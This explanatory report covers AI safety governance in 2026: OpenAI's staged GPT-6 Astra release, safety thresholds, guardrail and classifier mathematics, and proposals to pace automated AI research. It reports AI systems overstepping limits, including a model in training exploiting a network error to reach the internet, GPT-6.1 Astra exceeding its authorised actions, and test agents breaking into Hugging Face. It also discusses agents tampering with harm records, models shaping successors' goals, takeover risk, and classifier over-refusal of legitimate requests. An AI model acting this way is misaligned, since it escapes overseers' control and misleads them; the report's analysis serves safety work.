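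OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers were to follow within days. OpenAI limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more people working on defence. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares this with Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model.

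For Astra, then, the Critical threshold was a gate. OpenAI began selling the model 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical, and the lasting restrictions limited who could use certain abilities, not how capable the model could be. That may have been the right decision, but the public could not check it independently because the test results came from OpenAI. The company did publish a system card, a long report on the model's tests and safeguards. According to the card's change log (OpenAI, 2026), the company had updated some of the alignment tests by 22 September, after the release.

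### GPT-6.1 Astra and the promised rewrite

An incident, rather than a threshold, prompted OpenAI's broadest halt. On 20 September, a model in training used a network configuration error to get limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company later built a system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command.

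OpenAI also held back Astra's successor. In late September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the company had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company was holding the model back to give itself more time to meet its safety standards. This stopped the release but not necessarily further work on the model.

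The problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was its behaviour, whereas capability thresholds concern what a model can do. A model could be no more capable than its predecessor but more dangerous because it exceeds its instructions more often. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards against misaligned models in some cases, but it sets no misbehaviour score at which a release must stop. The decision to hold the model back may therefore have been stricter than OpenAI's written thresholds required.

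In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its safety policy before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, when Astra may already have reached that level, the company told reporters that it was rewriting the policy (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). Two weeks later, it still used the 2025 definition of Critical to classify Astra.

The rewrite does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May, the company still described the 2025 policy as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. The company was still working on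 a framework to require this.

OpenAI has changed its practice in the meantime. In November it described three stages: research in isolated systems, use by its own staff, and release to customers. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. These reviews are sensible, and they cover the research stage, when the Hugging Face incident happened. But OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, without making clear when it must. Until OpenAI publishes the new policy, outsiders can't tell exactly which results would make it stop.

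### Common standards between companies

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, adds outside auditors. The accord is voluntary (MercoPress, *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord*, 2026). CNA reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic met administration officials on 3 December and agreed to dates for some of the work.

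| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including controls to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

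None of these commitments limits capability, because a company could meet every date and still release a model of any strength. An auditor might still make a company's thresholds more credible by checking whether the company ran the tests it promised and then followed its own rules, if the auditor can see the evidence and publish what it finds.

OpenAI has begun to give outsiders that kind of access. In November, it signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators, partly to meet its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the kind of training the company paused in August. Depending on their work, the evaluators can see unfinished models, source code and training data. They will report publicly, but their assessments do not count as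 approval. California sued OpenAI in November too, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the limits could rise as safety techniques improve, and that a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time its models were about to pass one. OpenAI does not specify how anyone would enforce the limits.

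One proposal is to measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options, so a lower number is better. Perplexity falls when a developer uses more compute or better training methods, so a limit on it would resemble a limit on effective compute and would become outdated more slowly than a limit set at a fixed number of operations.

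OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom. Those improvements could be large, since Davidson and colleagues found that on many tests step-by-step reasoning helped more than a ninefold increase in training compute would. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests, but outsiders can't check the perplexity figures it has published, which come from its internal code.

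OpenAI wants the criteria for the first limit to focus on whether people can monitor a model. This would be a demanding condition because Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

Companies can also slow down when no threshold requires it. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and told TechCrunch that the decision had nothing to do with safety incidents. A common standard would reduce the competitive disadvantage of such delays, because rivals would have to follow the same limits.

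### Different limits for different users

A single cap applies equally to a hospital's security team and an anonymous stranger. Under tiered access, a developer lets people it has reason to trust use stronger capabilities. The critical level in the formula for a cap is higher for a trusted group because its members are less likely to misuse the model and easier to identify if they do.

OpenAI already has several levels of access to its cybersecurity tools. Most customers get Astra with protections that can block advanced security work, including some legitimate work. The Daybreak Blue programme is for defenders, and Daybreak Red is for customers with permission to test systems by attacking them. In November OpenAI offered some Daybreak Red customers GPT-6 Cyber, a more specialised model that it also rates Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports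 that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and to help develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. Defenders can use such results to repair software, but the model would also be extremely useful to criminals, so a cap set for the general public would have kept it from both.

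*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes a general system run by regulators or an independent standards body instead of by developers.

| Tier | Models | Who may use them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning | Deliberately limited in capability | Anyone, even anonymously |
| Exploration | Substantial capability, but below the most advanced | Registered users, with stricter checks for stronger models |
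| Frontier | At or near the most advanced | Vetted organisations with full records of use |

Four things determine a model's tier: its capability, how independently it acts, how serious mistakes would be where people use it, and its declared purpose and safety record. The model goes in the highest tier that any of them indicates. For example, a moderately capable model that can acquire resources and create other agents would move towards the frontier tier because of its independence, even if it were called an educational tool.

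Under this system, developers could not offer the weights of frontier models for download. Once people have copied the weights, the developer can't revoke access, so it can't keep the model in a tier. Toh and Jain also cite a study in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, whose weights are public, for less than $200 of computing.

Limiting a model to vetted customers could greatly reduce harm. Anterola and colleagues estimate that it would cut the added harm from cybercrime about 200-fold compared with public access, although that factor is their own assumption. The benefit depends on how well the developer vets its customers and how well those customers protect their accounts. It is smaller for dangers such as biological weapons, because one person who gets past these safeguards could cause a catastrophe.

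Toh and Jain would set the boundaries between tiers using thresholds and tests that companies and governments already have, rather than deriving new numbers. A dangerous ability that those tests miss could therefore be placed in too low a tier.

Restricting customers' access also does not prevent harm before release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in OpenAI's own test, and no customer had access to them. Toh and Jain therefore combine their tiers with a separate capability boundary above which nobody should build or deploy a system, however carefully they control access.

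## Limits on single actions and requests

A developer can also leave a model's abilities alone and use a guardrail, a program that examines each proposed action or answer before it takes effect and either allows or blocks it. These checks are especially useful for AI agents, which may send emails, move money or delete files without asking a person each time.

### Adding the allowance to the estimate

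A harm-probability guardrail makes the same comparison for every action:

block if estimated chance of harm + allowance for uncertainty > threshold

Suppose the threshold is 1%, and an agent proposes to delete some old files. The guardrail estimates a 0.5% chance that this destroys something important. The estimate is rough, though, and the true chance could plausibly be as high as 2%, so the allowance is 1.5 percentage points:

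0.5% + 1.5% = 2%

The guardrail blocks the deletion, even though its best estimate is half the threshold. If the agent then finds backups of most of the files, the estimate might fall to 0.2% and the upper bound to 0.6%, and the guardrail would allow the same deletion. The margin varies between actions, and an agent can shrink it by gathering information.

A threshold for single actions doesn't limit the total risk. If an agent takes 25 independent actions, each with a 1% chance of harm, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − 0.99^25, or about 22%. To keep the total below 1%, the threshold for each action would have to be about 0.04%.

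### Where the upper bound comes from

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses competing theories of how the world works to derive the upper bound on the probability that an action will cause harm. Each theory gives its own estimate of that probability and has a posterior, which is how plausible the theory is given a starting assumption (the prior) and the data so far.

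Suppose two theories about the file deletion remain. The first has a posterior of 80% and gives a 0.125% chance of harm. The second has a posterior of 20% and gives a 2% chance. The weighted average is

0.8 × 0.125% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.5%

A guardrail that used the average would allow the deletion, but a cautious one would use the 2% figure because the second theory is still plausible.

To decide which theories the guardrail can ignore, Bengio and colleagues rank them by posterior and keep each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. The second theory has 20% of that combined posterior, so the guardrail keeps it if α is 0.1. If α is 0.25, the guardrail drops it, the upper bound falls to 0.125%, and the deletion goes ahead.

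Their main result is a guarantee about this upper bound. Let δ be the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If

α < δ × prior of the true theory

then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the upper bound is never below the true chance of harm, for any action at any time. This holds even if the agent's earlier actions affect the data, as they usually would.

They also prove a simpler bound for independent observations from an unchanging source. The guardrail selects the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability, which is again the second theory (its product is 0.4%, against 0.1% for the first). After enough observations, the selected theory's estimate is at least as high as the true chance of harm. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed, and few agents would meet the independence condition.

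Both results assume that the true theory is on the list and has a prior above zero, which is a strong assumption for an agent working in the real world. Nobody knows the prior of the true theory, so a developer can't check whether α is small enough. The guardrail would also need exact posteriors, while a practical system would approximate them with a neural network. Bengio and colleagues list the resulting errors as an open problem, including the possibility that an agent learns to exploit them.

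An agent might also tamper with the record of harm. The theories "this causes harm" and "this causes a record of harm" make identical predictions until the first tampering, so earlier data can't distinguish them. A small enough α will probably keep both on the list. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail then has a chance to block the first attempt.

### Harm prevented and reward lost

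Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a known set of features, and a hidden list determines which features pay. The agent learns about the list from each payout and favours arms it expects to pay well. However, the machine explodes if a payout exceeds a limit. The researchers set this limit near the average payout of the best arm so that the agent's goal would conflict with safety.

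The guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion exceeds the threshold. A game ends after 25 pulls, after an explosion, or when the guardrail has blocked every arm. The results are averages over 10,000 games.

| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knows the hidden list | Almost none at low thresholds, many at 10% | Generally higher than with the weighted average |
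| Weighted average of theories | None at low thresholds, frequent at higher ones | Generally lower than with full knowledge |
| Upper bound, α near 0 | Few | Low, because it forbids almost every arm |
| Upper bound, middling α | Similar to the weighted average | Similar to the weighted average |
| Upper bound, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher, until early explosions cut games short |

A loose threshold is unsafe even with perfect knowledge. If every pull had a 10% chance of an explosion, 93% of games would end in one.

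In this experiment, the guarantee applied only at settings so cautious that the guardrail forbade almost everything. The hidden list has ten yes-or-no entries, so there are 1,024 equally likely theories at the start. For a 5% chance of failure, α has to be below 0.05 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.00005, and any α above about 0.001 carries no guarantee at all. At intermediate settings, the upper bound sometimes led to more explosions and less reward than the simple average, and sometimes the reverse.

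With a large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of arms that had a 50% chance of exploding. Its estimates were still high enough for most arms overall, because it overestimated the danger of the safer ones. A developer who checked only the overall figure would miss the errors on the most dangerous actions.

### From theory to working guardrails

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals of its own, as a guardrail for an untrusted AI. It could block an action if the chance of harm crossed a threshold, or if harm were plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that such a guardrail must be as intelligent as the AI it oversees. A developer who had a guardrail that capable, and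 could run it with similar compute, would have little reason to use the untrusted AI.

A newer design partly avoids this objection by leaving out the untrusted agent. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes that ordinary, auditable code put questions to a predictor and act on its answers. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much compared with withholding it.

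A limit on relative odds can allow a large increase in risk when the risk is already high. A rule that allows the odds to double would let the chance of harm rise from 0.5% to about 1%, but also from 20% to 33%. The rule also depends on withholding an answer being the safe option, which it may not be in a medical emergency. Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit on the total risk from all the system's answers, since many small increases can add up.

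Their proof addresses the danger that training produces a predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Among predictors with similar training scores,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ dangerous share before training × enrichment factor

The enrichment factor is the largest factor by which training could multiply the share of dangerous predictors. For a hypothetical example, if one predictor in a billion were dangerous at the start and the factor were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous one would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that the starting share and the factor should both be small because the training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, but they have not measured either. The proof doesn't cover uncoordinated mistakes from too little data or computing power, so it only partly solves the earlier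 problem of approximation errors.

Other researchers do without a list of theories and learn from past cases. *ProbGuard* (2025) uses records of earlier runs to estimate the probability that an agent will stay safe, and intervenes when this falls below a threshold. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, guard agents that operate a phone. A model scores the risk of each tap or keystroke, and the system picks the highest threshold that satisfies

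(harmful actions allowed + 1) ÷ (actions in the calibration set + 1) ≤ harm budget

With 999 labelled actions and a budget of 1%, the threshold may let through at most nine harmful ones, since (9 + 1) ÷ 1,000 = 1%. The budget then holds on average if new actions resemble the labelled ones.

Feng and colleagues say a 1% budget means that at most 1% of the agent's autonomous actions are harmful, but the formula is looser. It measures the harmful actions the guardrail allows as a share of all the actions the agent proposes. If the guardrail blocks half the proposals, up to 2% of the actions it allows could be harmful. If 0.5% of proposals are harmful, the guardrail could allow them all and stay within budget.

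On 150 harmful phone tasks, an agent's harm rate was 4.37% with the CORA guardrail and 3.58% without it. CORA's rate of unnecessary intervention was 19.23% on those tasks and 0.42% on 150 harmless ones. The agent achieved the right outcome on 80% of the harmful tasks with CORA and 44% without it. The harm rates aren't a completely fair comparison, because an agent that gives up early has fewer chances to do harm, but they give no evidence that CORA reduced harm.

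In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) found that guardrails brought a clear reduction but had a serious drawback. Ray put an agent through 949 test runs without a guardrail, and again with each of two guardrails, while attackers tried to hijack the agent.

| Guardrail | Actions blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Light | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
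| Strict | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The strict guardrail prevented 41 successful attacks, but the agent completed about 70 fewer tasks. The light guardrail's smaller effect on attacks could be due to chance. In a closer comparison of 389 runs, the strict guardrail stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only with it. Blocking one action changes what the agent tries next, so a developer can't work out a guardrail's effect from recordings of an unguarded agent.

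Ray also asked 23 models to pick out 35 attack goals from among 97 ordinary instructions. To miss at most 5% of the attacks, every model had to block everything. This was probably due more to the size of the test than to the models. Only half of the 35 attacks were available for setting the threshold. By the same kind of formula as CORA's, 18 examples with no misses give (0 + 1) ÷ (18 + 1) = 5.3%, just above the target. A target of 0.1% would need at least 999 examples, and nobody has that many for the rarest and worst harms.

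### Screening requests and answers

AI companies already screen chatbot conversations with classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless. A classifier gives each request or answer a score, and the company blocks those above a threshold. In a hypothetical example, users send 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful.

| Threshold score | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests refused |
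| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 40 | 1,000 (0.01%) |
| 0.5 | 15 | 10,000 (0.1%) |
| 0.1 | 3 | 200,000 (2%) |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 catches 25 more harmful requests, with 360 additional wrongful refusals for each one caught. Lowering it further to 0.1 catches another 12, with nearly 16,000 additional wrongful refusals for each.

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. When blocking has no effect on later requests, Ray's decision rule amounts to blocking if

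chance of harm × cost of a miss ≥ chance of no harm × cost of a wrongful refusal

If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the company should block any request with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful. This works only if the classifier's score is a realistic probability, and many classifiers give only a label. *ProbGuard* (2026), unrelated to the earlier system except in name, estimates the probability that a partly written answer will turn out unsafe. Its developers trained it on estimates from many sampled continuations. A guardrail can also have two thresholds. *DreamGuard* (2026) has one for putting suspicious actions on hold and another, set to allow fewer false alarms, for blocking actions outright.

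A better classifier can reduce one kind of mistake without adding much of the other. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often three Claude models refused to engage with biological sequences. Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of toxins and 37.6% of harmless sequences. Opus 4.8 refused almost as many toxins (76.4%) but only 6.6% of the harmless sequences, while Haiku 4.5 refused nothing. A refusal doesn't prove that a model recognised the toxin, so these figures only roughly measure how well each model tells toxins from harmless sequences.

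Such improvement has a theoretical limit. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for some policies, no program can both block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one. The proof doesn't set a minimum error rate, so it doesn't rule out a very low one.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show how much the costs can fall in practice. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what Claude may discuss, mainly to prevent help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives these figures for the 2025 version and its January 2026 successor, the newest version with published figures:

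| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |

Testers also found fewer serious weaknesses per attempt in the new version, so Anthropic didn't get fewer refusals simply by raising the threshold.

Much of the saving comes from screening in two stages. In an intermediate design that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a small classifier checks every conversation and passes about 10% to a larger one, which costs three times as much to run. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per conversation, the average cost is

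1/3 + 10% × 1 = 0.43

This takes less than half the compute of using the larger classifier for everything. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without much harm, because it only passes conversations on to the larger one. The final version reduces the first stage's compute further by using a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers Claude has already produced internally while writing its answer.

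The 0.05% comes from a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues call it a shadow deployment, which normally means the classifiers flag conversations without blocking them.

Specialists can face a much higher refusal rate than the average over all traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the original system wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one general test, but 26% of those in a much harder one. A chemist would therefore have found that system far more obstructive than the 0.38% average suggests. Larger classifiers wrongly flagged fewer of these questions.

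### One harmful request in 100,000

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% sounds negligible, but its effect depends on how rare harmful requests are. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, the other 99,999 produce

99,999 × 0.1% ≈ 100

wrongful blocks. Even if the classifier catches every harmful request, only about 1% of its blocks are correct. With the same share of harmful requests, Anthropic's 2025 rate of 0.38% would mean about 380 wrongful blocks for each harmful request, and the 2026 rate of 0.05% about 50. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.001%.

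Wrongly refusing a hundred requests may be reasonable if it stops one person from making a biological weapon, but it would be hard to justify for stopping one rude poem. At this ratio, about 99 out of 100 blocked requests are innocent, so a company should be wary of treating a block as evidence against the user.

The second stage of a two-stage system has an easier task because a larger share of the requests it receives are harmful. If the first stage forwards 10% of the traffic, including every harmful request, that share rises from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. Screening a riskier group also raises the share. If one request in 100 from certain accounts were harmful, a classifier with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would wrongly block only about one request for every ten harmful ones.

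Vetted professionals, by contrast, often ask legitimate questions that resemble dangerous ones. Tiered access, which OpenAI uses for Astra's restricted cyber functions, lets a company set a higher threshold for these professionals without raising it for everyone else.

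## Limits on compute shares and on monthly risk

Even a guardrail that checks everything an AI agent does doesn't prevent its developer from training a far more capable successor. A limit on how the developer divides its compute addresses this more directly by slowing the research that leads to new models. Another approach is to cap the developer's estimated risk of causing a catastrophe in any one month.

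These limits are mainly a response to the automation of AI research. If models do most of the work of building better models, AI could advance too fast for safety research to keep up. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development, according to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. The same month, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. That plan relies on international cooperation, so in August the group added proposals that the United States could adopt alone.

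### Four ways to slow AI research

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes four options, which the group worked out in about a week and calls tentative.

| Option | Rule in the group's example |
| --- | --- |
| Pause | All compute goes to running existing models for customers |
| Minimum shares | At least 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research |
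| Older models | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research |
| Risk cap | Each company's existential risk stays below 1% a month |

The group would start with the pause, which needs the least preparation, and then move to either minimum shares or older models. It considers the risk cap the best option if governments can carry it out well, but also the hardest.

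During a pause, companies would keep earning money from their existing models but couldn't train better ones. They could still stockpile training data and find cheaper ways to run models, so research might restart from a stronger position than the one it stopped in.

The minimum shares amount to a cap on everything else:

100% − 70% − 25% = 5%

A company could spend that 5% on making its models more capable and label the work safety research. Auditors would struggle to catch this because much research is both. The AI Futures Project would therefore have them check whether the company has published its code and results, which is easier to verify. A company that used its safety share to improve its models would then pay for the compute and share the benefit with its competitors.

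But companies won't want to use their best secret methods in experiments they have to publish, so the safety research may reveal little about their most advanced models. The group suggests starting with a safety share of about 5%, allowing companies to withhold details such as a model's design, and raising the share to 25% once the arrangement works. Companies could also abuse the customer share if an outside firm paid to use a model, generated training data with it and sold the data back. To prevent this, companies would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

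The rule about older models has the greatest effect when progress is fast, because a nine-month-old model is then furthest behind. People who doubt that AI research will speed up dramatically have less reason to object, since they would expect the rule to change little. The rule would also delay when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals. But a commenter on the AI Futures Project's post pointed out that it is hard to say when training ends. Developers often keep fine-tuning a model after its main training, and it's unclear whether each update would restart the nine months.

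Readers also disputed the group's claim that the US government could require companies to slow down today. One argued that no federal statute mentions compute shares or capability caps, and that a new law and the rules under it would take four to six years. Another replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. These are only blog comments, but they raise a real legal question, and the post doesn't name a statute that would authorise any of the four options.

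### Where the 1% comes from

The figure of 1% a month comes from a worked example. The example covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering, which the AI Futures Project calls the Automated Coder, to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The group supposes that this period lasts 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. It supposes that the United States could use a risk cap to reduce that chance to about 40% and stay ahead of China.

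To turn 40% into a monthly figure, it helps to convert it into a cumulative hazard, because hazards add up from month to month and from company to company, whereas probabilities don't:

−ln(1 − 0.40) = 0.511

Three leading companies share this amount equally. The monthly limit for each then depends on how long the period lasts:

- 18 months: 0.511 ÷ (3 × 18) = 0.95%
- 30 months: 0.511 ÷ (3 × 30) = 0.57%

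The 1% cap therefore fits the 18 months the group expects development to take without rules. But a risk cap would probably slow companies down. The group thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, so the period could grow to 30 months. If all three companies ran at 1% a month for that long, the cumulative hazard would be 0.90, and the chance of a takeover would be 59% instead of 40%.

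The number of companies matters just as much. If six companies each ran a 1% monthly risk of a takeover for 18 months, the cumulative hazard would be 1.08, or a 66% chance of a takeover, even though each company obeyed the rule. A per-company limit therefore has to fall whenever another company reaches the frontier.

A 1% risk is extraordinarily high by the standards of other industries. The group itself compares it with aviation, and notes that the event in question would be much worse than a plane crash. It chose the number by asking how far the United States could reduce the risk on its own, with the option of adjusting the limit later in response to what China does. The 1% is the group's guess at the least bad result available. Unlike a cap derived by the four steps, it has no margin, and nobody claims that it is safe.

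### Who would estimate the risk

Nobody can directly measure the existential risk a company poses, so the AI Futures Project would have governments appoint several independent assessors with the same access as the company's employees. Each would estimate the risk for a coming period, and a weighted average of the estimates would determine whether the company met the limit. The assessors have to estimate the risk in advance because there would be no chance to learn from an irreversible catastrophe.

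An average of very different estimates depends almost entirely on the highest one. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.01%, 0.1% and 2.9%. The average is about 1%, so the company is right at the limit. If the government replaces the most worried assessor with someone who agrees with the second, the average falls to 0.07%, well below the limit. The choice of assessors could therefore matter more than the choice of limit.

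Experience would do little to correct bad estimates. A company whose true hazard was 3% a month, three times the limit, would still have a 70% chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe, compared with 89% for a company at the 1% limit. Since a year without a catastrophe is likely in both cases, it would be weak evidence about which assessor was right.

The assessors also need to agree on what counts as an AI takeover, since one might happen in many small steps. The group mentions late signs, such as a billion deaths, and early ones, such as a chief executive who can no longer switch off the company's own data centre. By the time a late sign appears, governments may be unable to do anything. Early signs are more useful but vaguer. Two assessors using different definitions could produce estimates that differ by a large factor even if they agree on all the facts.

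The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that companies would press assessors for low estimates, and that a government could use a subjective judgement to punish a company it disliked. That would be harder with a compute share that applies equally to everyone. It adds that a cap on near-term risk may give companies little reason to fund safety research that will help only years later. METR already assesses risk at several companies, but its report gives no numerical estimates, so a central part of the scheme doesn't yet exist.

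Access is another problem. Readers of the AI Futures Project's post observed that METR's access is voluntary, so a company could withdraw it just when the findings became damaging. Bank examiners have a legal right to enter banks, and AI assessors would need a similar right before a company's risk estimate could restrict its training.

The argument for a risk cap is that every other limit is indirect. A company that catches its model trying to shape its successor's goals should take that model out of use, not just slow down by half. A risk cap rewards the company for doing so, and for choosing a safer design that costs more to run, while a limit on compute shares rewards neither. This is a good reason to have assessors look at companies closely, but a weaker reason to make a law depend on whether the assessors' average risk estimate is 0.9% or 1.1%.

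### A limit that starts only if research speeds up

The Institute for Progress proposed a conditional version of pacing in August 2026. The government would identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company passed a threshold, the government and companies would consider moving staff and compute to other work, such as serving customers, developing applications, making models safer, or strengthening society's defences against cyberattacks and disease.

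This is a trigger threshold rather than a cap, and it is mild because crossing it only starts a decision about whether to act. The Institute for Progress does not argue that the current level of automation justifies reallocation. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main centre for evaluating AI, to write guidelines in advance so that officials don't have to improvise. It fears that a frightened public might otherwise demand cruder measures, such as a ban on new data centres.

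The main advantage of such a limit is that people can support it while disagreeing about the future. Someone who thinks automated research will never bring a dramatic acceleration can accept a threshold they expect nobody to reach, while someone who expects an acceleration next year gets a plan for it. According to the Institute for Progress, even paced automated research might be much faster than today's research, as long as dangerous abilities did not jump every week or every day.

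It is hard to decide when the condition has been met. The Institute for Progress cites Anthropic's measurements, which suggest that its Mythos models started a faster trend in AI capability, and Epoch AI's independent measurements, which showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. A threshold based on the first set might already be close, while one based on the second would be far off. Postponing this decision keeps the proposal's burden low, but it is also the proposal's main risk. If research accelerated sharply, a government that only then began to argue about the measurements would have little time to finish.

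### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

Extra time reduces the danger from AI only if someone uses it to make AI safer. Gan (2026) builds a mathematical model around this point in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In the model, a regulator promises to keep the hazard in every month below a risk ceiling. The regulator also promises that each level of capability will arrive by a deadline, so that a rival doesn't take the lead. Gan asks whether the regulator can keep both promises without knowing how productive safety research will be.

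The model separates two sources of danger. State hazard comes from using an AI system of a given capability, and it accumulates every month the system is in use. Step hazard comes from advancing to a more capable system whose behaviour nobody yet knows. It depends on how much capability the developer adds, regardless of how long that takes.

Mountaineering has a similar difference, an analogy Gan also uses. A climber at high altitude is in danger every day from cold and thin air, and can also fall on each stretch of the route. Climbing at half the speed doubles the days of exposure but doesn't change the number of stretches where the climber could fall.

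Safety knowledge, written S, reduces both hazards:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Gan measures S by the protection it gives. Each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard, since e^(−0.69) is about 0.5. In the basic version of the model, whatever researchers learn from today's AI models protects equally well against later ones.

Gan's scenario takes its 18 months at full speed, 75% chance of catastrophe and maximum delay of 12 months from the AI Futures Project's example. The developer's compute doubles every six months. Gan assumes for illustration that, at full speed, the developer uses 50% of its compute for research on more capable models, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Gan calculates the productivity of safety research by treating the fall in the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40% as the result of a one-year pause at the start. This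 implies that a month of safety research at the usual 5% share removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

None of these figures is a measurement. The AI Futures Project chose the two probabilities "for the sake of example", and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe. The model is useful for seeing how the quantities depend on each other, but not for forecasting.

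### The least time a ceiling needs

Gan's ceiling for the three companies together is a hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% each. The minimum time needed to meet it follows in four steps:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month. (A hazard can be greater than 1 because it is a rate. At 2.82 a month, a catastrophe would come after about 11 days on average.) This is 57 times the ceiling.
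2. Safety knowledge has to reduce the hazard by that factor, so S must reach ln(57) = 4.05, which is nearly six halvings.
3. At the usual share of compute, S grows by 0.086 a month. With all compute in safety research, it grows by 0.236. Twenty times the compute makes learning only 2.74 times as fast, because Gan assumes strongly diminishing returns.
4. Dividing the knowledge needed by the fastest learning rate gives the minimum time.

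minimum time = ln(h ÷ c) ÷ fastest learning rate = 4.05 ÷ 0.236 = 17.2 months

Here h is the final model's unprotected state hazard and c is the ceiling. The deadline allows 18 + 12 = 30 months, so there seems to be enough time. But if safety research is only half as productive as assumed, the minimum doubles to 34.4 months and the regulator has to break one of the promises. The lowest productivity that could work is

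17.2 ÷ 30 = 0.57

times the assumed value. Below that, no rule can keep both promises, however cleverly the regulator designs it. Changing the order of the research doesn't help, because developers can't produce the knowledge any faster.

The calculation is also optimistic. It assumes the developer can spend every chip on safety research for the whole period, which would leave none for building the final model, and it omits step hazard.

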